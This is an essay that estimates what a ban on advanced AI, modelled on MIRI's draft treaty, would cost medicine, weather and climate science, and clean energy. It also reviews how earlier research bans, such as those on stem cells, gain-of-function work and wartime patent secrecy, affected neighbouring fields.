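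Designed antibodies had improved quickly by 2025 but were mostly still in the laboratory. Researchers usually find antibodies by immunising animals, screening huge collections, or taking them from survivors' blood. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16 percent of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound to their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, so a laboratory could hope to find a usable starting point in a couple of weeks. But binding is only the first requirement for a drug. MBP134, the antibody treatment now in trials against Bundibugyo, came from research on an Ebola survivor's antibodies. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) records that the trial, which also tests the antiviral drug remdesivir, enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the emergency began.

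AI-designed antibiotics have worked in mice. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues used AI to generate and screen more than 36 million possible compounds. They made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. One compound worked in mice infected with drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another in mice infected with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, but either could still fail in people.

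### From genome to vaccine in 326 days

Britain gave emergency approval to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first authorised for COVID-19, 326 days after the virus's genome was released, according to the World Economic Forum's *New 100 day goal set for faster equitable pandemic response* (2023). The table divides those 326 days into stages by start date. The last column is a rough estimate of the days that good AI tools might have saved, with a generous upper limit.

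| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Days AI might have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, first doses, animal tests and permission for a trial | 11 January to 23 April | 103 | 5 to 15 |
| Small trials to choose a vaccine and a dose | 23 April to 27 July | 95 | 10 to 30 |
| Large trial | 27 July to 18 November | 114 | 5 to 15 |
| Final review by the British regulator | 18 November to 2 December | 14 | 3 to 7 |
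| Total | | 326 | 23 to 67 |

AI could have saved very little time on design. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March 2020, 38 days before BioNTech did, though both companies used mRNA technology. That gap was about 25 times as long as Moderna's design step. Between design and the first dose, AI would have helped mainly with paperwork and the analysis of animal tests.

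AI could save the most time in the small trials. BioNTech and Pfizer tested several candidate vaccines before choosing one. A model that could reliably predict which candidate would produce the best immune response with the fewest side effects might have let them start with that one. They would still have had to find a safe dose and give each volunteer a second injection three weeks after the first.

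Researchers in the large trial had to wait until enough volunteers caught COVID-19, and the final analysis used 170 cases among more than 40,000 people. Better forecasts might have helped the companies choose places where infections were about to rise, but the wait could not have been much shorter without more infections. AI could have checked data and found errors during the final review, though the regulator had begun reading results before the trial ended.

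With these savings, Britain could have authorised the vaccine between day 259 and day 303. Day 259 was 26 September, when the world had recorded about 33 million cases, roughly half as many as in early December. Authorising the vaccine that early would have been a large benefit, though it would have prevented illness only once people received it.

A vaccine on day 100 would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that CEPI calculated the shortest possible time with current practices as 250 days. Even the most generous estimate in the table leaves 159 days to cut by other means. Companies would need vaccine technology with a long safety record, factories ready to switch products, and trial plans that regulators had approved in advance. Regulators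 might also have to authorise a vaccine on evidence of a good immune response, before a large trial had shown that it prevented disease.

### Trials, factories and politics

The COVID-19 timeline and the Bundibugyo response both support the view that vaccines depend much more on trials, factories and politics than on AI. Scientific American reports that Moderna could design several vaccine candidates as soon as it had the genetic sequence. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough material for the first trials of an Oxford vaccine, and that volunteers received their first doses 80 days after the first reported case. That interval was more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

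The next stage took about four months. On 13 October, the trial to test whether vaccines prevented the disease was still awaiting ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The Oxford vaccine entered the trial on 30 November, 197 days after the emergency began. By then the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses.

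CEPI found that laboratories had the methods and survivors' blood samples they needed to measure immune responses, but lost time moving the samples and negotiating agreements between countries. Money was also short, and in August CEPI was asking for another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. Lurie and Kelland, who both work at CEPI, conclude that faster design is not enough if factories, trials and regulators can't keep pace.

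Preparation can save far more time than any design tool. When Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, broke out in Rwanda in 2024, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within 10 days because doses already existed, according to *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*. Factories were also a major constraint during COVID-19. Oxford's partners released their billionth vaccine dose 566 days after the virus's genome was published. *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine* reports an estimate that a billion doses could have been ready before the end of May 2020, more than a year earlier, if the manufacturing method had been known and enough factories had been on standby. Those doses would have helped only if safety and efficacy tests had been just as fast.

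Most of these improvements would still be possible under a ban on AI. Governments could build standby factories and agree on trial plans without AI.

But AI may help most before a virus's genome is released, and counting days from the release leaves out that period. The first COVID-19 vaccines needed little machine learning partly because coronaviruses were already well understood. Researchers had studied Ebola and its relatives for more than a decade before 2026 but still had little data on Bundibugyo vaccines. Scientists can't give every dangerous virus that much attention. If AI lets a small team design good antigens for dozens of neglected viruses, a vaccine might already be in storage when the next epidemic begins, as one was in Rwanda. A ban that slowed this work would do harm that a timeline starting with the genome's release doesn't measure.

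AI might also shorten some of the administrative delays. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) reports that CEPI and the health organisation PATH began testing in late 2025 whether AI could speed up the writing of trial protocols. CEPI also plans an AI system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, that would combine data on genomes, vaccine designs, trials and regulatory applications (CEPI, *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*). These tools could help people prepare documents faster, but ministers and ethics committees would still have to approve the documents.

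### AI-designed drugs in ordinary medicine

Drug companies have had longer than vaccine makers to test AI's designs in people. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counts the results up to 2023. In Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but drugs usually fail in Phase II because their developers misunderstood the disease.

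One of the most promising results since then is for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial would have to confirm this.

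### What each kind of ban would cost

Losing access to existing models would do the most immediate damage. Biologists use AlphaFold routinely, and general models now write much of the code that analyses their data. If governments had to control inference, they would have little reason to restrict AlphaFold, because it can't do AI research. But epidemiologists might have to apply to use the best general models. Governments could reduce the harm by approving public-health laboratories before an outbreak.

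A limit on new narrow models would do less harm at first. Developers could keep improving small models such as EVEscape and most of the software for designing antigens. The limit would mainly affect large protein language models, some of which are already near the draft's cap. *Unveiling the ghost* suggests that such models have great potential for viruses with little data, because researchers can train them on proteins in general and then adapt them. Today's tools are weakest for these viruses. An approval process could also cause delays in an emergency. If inspectors took two weeks to approve a training run, that would be as long as the Serum Institute needed to make its first doses. A presumption of approval for outbreak research would mostly solve this.

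The harm from having no new general models is the hardest to estimate. Many of the days that AI might have saved in 2020 involve tasks that existing models can help with, such as drafting documents, checking data and improving forecasts. The main exception is choosing the best vaccine without first testing several in people, which accounts for up to 30 of the 67 days. No current model can reliably predict how human bodies will respond to a new vaccine or drug, which is also why AI-designed drugs do no better than others in Phase II. A much more capable model might learn to do this, but it would probably need far more data from human trials, which researchers could collect with or without a ban.

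## Weather forecasting, climate science and clean energy

Weather forecasters have the kind of data that vaccine designers lack. Instruments have recorded the atmosphere around the clock for decades, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Narrow AI has done very well under these conditions, and a ban like MIRI's draft treaty would undo little of what it has achieved. Climate projection and clean energy are harder, because researchers often need answers about climates or materials that nobody has observed yet.

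### How a learned weather model works

In a conventional forecast, a supercomputer simulates the weather a few minutes at a time by applying equations for motion, heat and moisture to each block of the atmosphere. A learned model usually contains no such equations. Developers train it on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then apply it repeatedly to its own output to forecast a week ahead.

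The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to most of Europe's weather services, runs both physics-based and machine-learned forecast models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. During training, the developers compared its output with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2022, and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the average squared error.

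AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, using the output of each step as the input for the next. Errors can build up along the way, so in a second stage of training, the developers had the model continue from its own predictions, for six hours at first and eventually for three days.

The model took about three days to train and can produce a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single A100 chip. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. That comparison somewhat favors AIFS, because it works on a coarser grid and still needs the physics system to supply its starting point.

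Learned models have also become more accurate than simulations on most measures. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind model that beat the best single physics forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Two years later, the company followed with GenCast, which produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outcome is. GenCast uses diffusion, the technique AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms, and it beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. Both results came from tests on past weather.

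Daily use of AIFS has since confirmed much of this. ECMWF put the single-forecast version into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of the physics-based forecasts. Based on Thompson and colleagues' figures, American forecasters would need roughly ten times as much computing power to cut their temperature errors by that much.

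The lack of physics sometimes causes errors. An early version of AIFS predicted negative amounts of rain, until the developers added a final step that turns any negative value into zero. The current version still predicts too little heavy rain.

### What learned models still take from physics

ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with a physics model, so a learned model trained on ERA5 learns partly from a simulation. The learned model also needs a complete picture of the atmosphere to start each forecast. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps in that picture, which ECMWF fills with its physics system. Some researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, but most learned models still depend on these physics-based starting conditions.

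This dependence caused trouble in May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded its physics system. The upgrade improved how the system represents oceans and sea ice, but it changed the starting conditions enough to make AIFS less accurate. The team had to retrain AIFS with five months of data from early versions of the new system (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). In parts of the Arctic, temperature errors were still about 30 percent larger than before when measured against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. AIFS was still generally more accurate there than the physics forecast when both were measured against real observations.

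Weather services would therefore need permission to retrain their models as well as run them. Under MIRI's draft they could retrain without approval at first, because training AIFS probably took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the approval threshold. If governments cut that threshold to a third each year to match progress, AIFS would need approval within about 18 months, though inspectors could easily grant it to a model that only forecasts weather.

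### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in real time in 2025. Each year it checks its own forecasts and those of the main computer models against what the storms did. The table gives average errors from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), with track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

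| 2025 season | Google DeepMind | NHC forecasters | European physics model | US physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days ahead | 41 | 49 | 65 | 79 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 173 | 169 | 175 | 362 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 2 days ahead | 39 | 41 | 54 | 55 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 87 | 112 | 136 | 159 |
| Atlantic peak wind, 2 days ahead | 12 | 13 | 24 | 20 |
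| Atlantic peak wind, 5 days ahead | 22 | 20 | 35 | 32 |

DeepMind's Atlantic track error two days ahead was more than a third smaller than the European physics model's. The five-day figures are less certain, because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions before issuing their own, so AI probably made the official forecasts more accurate. Specialised physics models of hurricanes still predicted wind strength in the eastern Pacific better than DeepMind's model did beyond two days ahead.

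DeepMind's model has done at least as well in the 2026 season. By early September, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than NHC's, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Those figures are preliminary and come from a former NHC branch chief. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle.

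AI weather forecasts still have weaknesses. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell jumped around from one run to the next, Lowry notes, whereas NHC changes its forecasts gradually because officials order evacuations based on them. ECMWF's AI forecasts underestimated hurricane winds so badly in 2025 that historical averages would have been more accurate. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut that error to a third in tests, but so far it applies only to the single forecast.

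### Weather that nobody has seen before

AI weather models are trained on only a few decades of weather, so they might fail when a heatwave breaks the record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this with GraphCast and two similar models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat all three on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026).

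That conclusion may be too strong, because each of the three models gives only a single forecast and their training favors predicting an average. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and temperatures of 36°C and 42°C are equally likely. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so even a model with exactly the right odds would appear to miss the record half the time. An ensemble of forecasts would show both outcomes.

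*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physics ensembles on heat records over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the successor to GenCast, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A routine statistical correction made the physics ensemble about as good on this measure, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

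*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with four AI ensembles, which beat the physics ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every forecast length. For heat, their lead grew as temperatures rose further above the old record. For wind, it shrank as the margin over the old record grew and as forecasts got longer. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-forecast models, the ranking could reverse depending on which dataset they treated as the truth.

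The newer evidence is better, at least for heat, because most weather services use ensembles. But a local record is a weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature that is unheard of in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every storm of Category 3 or above from a model's training data. The model could not then accurately forecast Category 5 storms. A model that had seen strong storms in one region did show promise at forecasting them in another. Learned models thus seem better at applying patterns from one region to another than at forecasting events unlike any in their data, and in a much warmer world, more of the weather would be new to every region.

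### Projecting the climate

Climate models have to simulate such a world. A learned model that works in six-hour steps takes 40 steps to forecast ten days but almost 44,000 to simulate 30 years, so small errors have far more time to accumulate. Climate scientists also have to wait until 2080 to check a projection for that year against observations.

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from a nonprofit institute in Seattle, shows how much learned models have improved. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) examines three versions and finds all of them stable for at least four decades. However, the user must supply the sea surface temperature and sea ice extent, and with them much of the warming that a climate model is supposed to predict. Two of the versions were trained only on simulations in which sea temperatures followed the same cycle every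 year, so their training data contained no warming trend.

Sea temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together in real data, which makes it hard for a model to learn the separate effect of each. ACE2, a later version of ACE, follows past warming well, but its response is not entirely realistic when scientists change only one of them. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (June 2026) takes up this problem with a newer version. Its developers wrote the paper themselves but used Claude to generate some of ACE's code, so general models are already helping scientists build narrow ones.

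Hybrid models keep some of the physics. Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale movements of air and uses a neural network for clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for its grid. Developers train the two parts together, so the network learns corrections that suit the equations. NeuralGCM forecasts about as well as leading weather models and can reproduce several decades of past climate when given the observed sea temperatures. It responded plausibly when its developers raised those temperatures by one or two degrees. With four degrees of warming, the simulated climate drifted, and the developers say the model does not extrapolate to very different climates.

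Other researchers have built learned components for conventional climate models. Clouds are an obvious target, because a model detailed enough to simulate them properly is too slow to run for a century. A network can learn from a short, detailed simulation and then be used in its place. Early networks failed in climates much warmer than the one they were trained on. Tom Beucler and colleagues partly solved this by describing the air in terms that change less as it warms. For example, warm air can hold more water than any air in the training data, but its relative humidity still ranges from 0 to about 100 percent.

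Machine-learned ocean models have a similar problem. Samudra, an ocean emulator, runs about 150 times faster than the simulation it imitates and can stay stable for centuries, but has struggled to do so while also warming by the right amount. Results are better over shorter periods. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version of AIFS with ocean waves cut errors in wave-height forecasts by about 10 percent, equivalent to roughly an extra day of warning.

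Most of this research could continue under MIRI's draft, and the limits on hardware are the greater threat to it. Learned models will need detailed data to imitate a world three degrees warmer, and only physics simulations can provide it. Slower supercomputers would therefore hold back both learned and conventional climate models.

### Materials, batteries, fusion and grids

AI has had fewer proven successes in clean energy than in weather forecasting. The best-known claim concerns materials. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable, meaning they would not lower their energy by breaking down into other compounds. GNoME used a neural network to estimate each candidate's energy, checked the promising ones with slower quantum-mechanical calculations, and trained the network further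 on the results. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that made them unsuitable for batteries. A related project, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, drew similar criticism. It reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that none of them was new. GNoME's list may still be useful as a starting point for searches, but it is far from being 380,000 discoveries that industry can use.

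Battery research shows more clearly where AI can save time. In 2020, a team led by researchers at Stanford and MIT looked for the best way to charge a battery in ten minutes without wearing it out. Their software predicted each battery's lifetime from its first few charges and chose which methods to test next. The team covered 224 methods in 16 days. Testing them all fully would have taken more than 500 days. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later screened 32 million candidate materials and built a working prototype battery with one that uses up to 70 percent less lithium. Neither result shows that a cheaper battery will reach the market, because a company still has to manufacture the material at scale and prove that it lasts.

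In fusion research, AI helps control the plasma, a gas so hot that magnets have to hold it away from the reactor walls. DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a network in simulation and in 2022 used it to adjust the 19 magnetic coils of a real reactor in Lausanne. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used another network to predict certain instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough for a controller to prevent them. These were short experiments on research machines, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

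Grid operators already use AI every day. They need to know how much wind and solar power to expect so they can arrange other supplies in advance. Partly for this purpose, Moldovan and colleagues added sunlight and wind speed at 100 metres, about the height of a turbine, to AIFS, which forecasts both a day further ahead than the physics model with the same accuracy. Google reported in 2019 that forecasting its wind farms' output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their power by roughly 20 percent. Utilities also use AI to spot failing transformers and to carry more power on existing lines.

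Nearly all of these are small, narrow models that a ban like MIRI's would leave in place. Better general models might add to their contributions, for example by identifying why a promising material fails, but that benefit is still a prediction.

### AI's net effect on emissions

A ban would also save some of the electricity that AI uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres' consumption to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be about 3 percent of the world's electricity. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2035. In a presentation a year earlier, IEA (2025) had said these emissions could reach 500 million tonnes.

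Against this, well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's final consumption, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adoption. The savings would come from factories, buildings, transport and power systems that run more efficiently. Energy use emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so 3 percent is roughly 1,100 million tonnes, assuming that the saved energy is about as polluting as the average. The net effect is then:

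net saving = share of the potential adopted × 1,100 − emissions from data centres

Data centres also store files and run websites, so the table includes a case in which AI causes only half of their emissions. All figures are in millions of tonnes for 2035.

| Share of potential adopted | Gross saving | Net, if AI causes all data-centre emissions | Net, if AI causes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | −240 | −65 |
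| 25% | 275 | −75 | +100 |
| 50% | 550 | +200 | +375 |
| 100% | 1,100 | +750 | +925 |

AI breaks even when users adopt about 32 percent of the potential savings in one case and 16 percent in the other. Adoption could well fall short of those levels. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption, and policies to promote AI in energy cover less than half of energy demand.

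The table also leaves out economic growth. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, which might cancel the whole 3 percent saving. The extra energy would probably be cleaner than average, because most of the growth would be in services and rich countries. The growth would also raise people's incomes.

A ban like MIRI's would probably lower emissions a little over the first decade. It would prevent some of the growth in data centres, but wouldn't shut them all down, because people could keep running existing general models. The IEA's savings come from known uses of AI, most of which need only narrow models, which the ban would allow. A ban that also cut off narrow tools could raise emissions, but only if utilities and factories would otherwise have adopted those tools widely.

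### Whether invention or deployment is the bottleneck

The stronger climate argument against a ban is that the world still needs new technology. In its 2021 roadmap to net-zero emissions, the IEA estimated that almost half of the cuts needed in 2050 would come from technologies that were not yet on the market. By 2023 it had lowered the share to about 35 percent. That share of today's emissions is roughly 13 billion tonnes a year.

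Even a short delay to these technologies could add more emissions than a ban would avoid by saving electricity. Suppose the emissions they cut would otherwise grow steadily from almost nothing in 2030 to 13 billion tonnes a year in 2050. Delaying them all by one year would add about 650 million tonnes a year over that period, nearly twice what the IEA projects for all data centres combined in 2035. A ban would do this much damage only if AI would have brought the technologies forward by a year, and nobody knows whether it would.

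There are good reasons to doubt it. Most of the technologies that the IEA classes as "not yet on the market" have already been invented. They are prototypes and demonstration plants, such as low-carbon steelworks, that need investors, customers and permits. The share fell between 2021 and 2023 partly because companies began to commercialise sodium-ion batteries, with little help from general AI. The IEA expects existing technologies to deliver more than 80 percent of the cuts needed by 2030.

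Grid capacity often limits clean energy more than a lack of knowledge does. In 2023, the IEA counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects waiting for a connection, half of them at an advanced stage. Better software could help operators use existing lines more fully, but someone still has to build new ones and persuade nearby residents to accept them. A ban might help a little, because data centres compete with other users for transformers and grid connections. But technology companies have also paid for some clean energy that might not have found another buyer, including the largest battery project so far by energy capacity.

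Deployment is therefore probably the main constraint on cutting emissions for the next ten or twenty years, and a conditional halt of that length would do little harm to the climate. A permanent ban would still be in force after the queues for grid connections had cleared. The remaining emissions would then come largely from the sources that are hardest to cut, such as cement and long-distance flights, and people might also want to remove carbon dioxide already in the air. Solving those problems cheaply may require scientific discoveries, though human researchers would have many decades to make them, using whatever narrow tools the ban allowed.

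## What earlier bans did to the fields around them

How much those researchers could achieve would depend partly on whether the ban's effects stayed within AI. Governments have restricted many technologies and lines of research, and the harm has spread to neighbouring work in five main ways. If a boundary is vague, cautious people avoid lawful work near it. If two fields share laboratories or materials, rules on one raise costs in the other. A field that loses its funding trains fewer students, so fewer go on to work in other fields. Stigma puts off scientists and sponsors even where the law allows the work. And when scientists can't publish or meet, people who would have built on their results never see them.

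Economists have measured some of these effects by comparing a restricted group with a similar unrestricted one. Most bans have no such comparison group, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes at the time.

### Vague boundaries

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10, including work on MERS in mice that scientists needed for testing vaccines and drugs. Officials had therefore stopped nearly twice as many projects as they ultimately wanted to. The rule depended on what an experiment might produce, which virologists often can't predict, just as AI developers often can't predict the results of a training run.

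An executive order of May 2025 was broader. It paused federal funding for any pathogen research that might produce one of several listed results, such as resistance to a useful drug, until officials had written a new policy. They missed the 120-day deadline for writing it. By July the NIH was suspending dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug-resistant strains to find better treatments, so a rule about resistance affects them even if they aren't trying to make a pandemic virus.

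Europe's limits on genetically modified (GM) crops also discouraged work that remained legal. Between 1998 and 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops because several governments refused to agree to any. Companies could still run field trials, but a study for the European Commission found that notifications of new trials fell by 76 percent after 1998. About 60 percent of the private companies in its survey had cancelled a GM research project. Opposition from shoppers and supermarkets was surely part of the reason. In 2018, the EU's highest court decided that the GM rules also covered crops made by gene editing, a technique that hardly existed when legislators wrote the rules.

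### Money, laboratories and students

Stem-cell research provides the best measurement of what happens when a government withdraws money. Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, and American scientists first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. States, companies and charities could still pay for both kinds of research, but a scientist who used both federal money and unapproved cells had to keep two separate laboratories. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that Fred Gage, who studied how the cells become brain cells, was limiting his effort in the field because such arrangements took time and resources from his other work.

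Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect on later research. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted how many new papers cited them each year. For comparison, they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American-based scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that no policy restricted. In simplified form, their calculation was:

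effect = (change in the US-to-foreign citation ratio for stem cells) ÷ (the same change for RNA interference)

A result of 1 would mean the policy had no visible effect, while 0.6 would mean American follow-on research was 40 percent lower than expected. The full statistical model also accounted for each paper's age and general popularity.

American follow-on research was about 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. If each year counts equally, the country lost nearly three years of work out of seven. By 2007 the gap was no longer clear.

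Leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, partly because they could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Less prestigious institutions recovered only partly. Americans who worked with foreign colleagues lost ground in 2001 but not afterwards.

Furman and colleagues could not separate the policy's effect from that of the political uncertainty before it. Some of the missing American work may also have moved abroad. Their study mostly measures damage to the restricted field, although much of that field was still eligible for federal money. The American share of follow-on papers also slipped from 2003 in research on adult and animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict and which might have gained from scientists switching into it. This is weak evidence that the policy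 harmed neighboring research, because the American share later fell in other unrestricted fields too.

The effects of lost training take longer to appear. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about 30 years. No federal law banned them, but costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, and regulators became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Fewer students chose nuclear engineering because there were few jobs. Between the mid-1980s and 2000, the number of nuclear engineering programmes and research reactors at American universities fell by about half. Materials scientists use neutrons from such reactors to study the structure of metals and plastics, and doctors use some of the isotopes the reactors produce. Regulation caused only part of this loss, and nobody has measured how much.

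### Stigma

In 2003, members of Congress questioned NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, HIV and drug use, and a campaign group circulated a list of more than 150 of the scientists involved. The NIH stood by the grants, but when the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed 82 of these scientists, about half said they now kept controversial words out of their grant applications. About a quarter had dropped whole topics. The survey had no comparison group, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to reply, but it suggests that political hostility can change research even without a ban.

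Psychedelic drugs are a larger and more disputed case. The United States banned LSD in 1966. It later put LSD and similar drugs in Schedule I, the legal category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and a United Nations treaty imposed similar controls in 1971. Scientists could still apply for licences. In *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015), the psychiatrist David Nutt, who has campaigned against these rules for years, calls the UN conventions perhaps the greatest restriction on medical and life-science research. He thinks they have held back neuroscience and new treatments, and that they obstruct medical research on cannabis. In *The Potential of LSD, Heroin, Marijuana and Other Controlled Substances*, he estimates that licences and bureaucracy can make research ten times as expensive, even when a laboratory uses only milligrams of a drug. That is one campaigner's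 estimate, but even a doubling of costs might well lead a scientist to choose another subject.

The law was one of several causes that together led the research to decline, according to *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, a review of historical scholarship. A 1962 law had already required American drug companies to prove in controlled trials that their products worked, and LSD did poorly in such trials. Between 1963 and 1968, the US government funded four trials of LSD against alcoholism. According to *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials*, the first two found no lasting benefit, though their patients received little or no psychotherapy. Scheduling probably did more harm later, by making it harder to try again with better methods.

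### Secrecy and lost contact

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one patent application in 25, and lifted nearly all of them in November 1945. An inventor under such an order could not obtain a patent or disclose the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal.

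Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies were more likely to leave a technical field after the war if the government had made a larger share of their wartime patent applications in that field secret. Making all of a company's applications in a field secret, rather than none, lowered its chance of patenting there by about 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 in 1951–55 and 25 in 1956–60. For companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the drop in 1946–50 was 67 points. Gross found no clear effect on companies with government research contracts, which already had a customer for their inventions.

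Some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. But large companies would probably have found that easier, and the effect was strongest among small ones. A peacetime secrecy law passed in 1951 may have helped prolong the effect.

Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to study how secrecy affected other inventors. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, looking at their chance of ever being cited. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 did 13 percentage points better on this comparison than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. The country thus seems to have lost a generation of follow-on inventions,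 but inventors eventually returned to the same ideas.

The orders did keep secrets, since new technical terms from the secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the war. A ban on publishing AI methods might work equally well, but it would then also keep the methods from scientists who wanted them for other purposes.

From 1914, the First World War cut scientists in Britain, France and later the United States off from their colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary, though both sides kept publishing research. After the war, the Allied side organised a boycott that lasted until June 1926. A German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library in about 26 days took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses in the 15 years before the war, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

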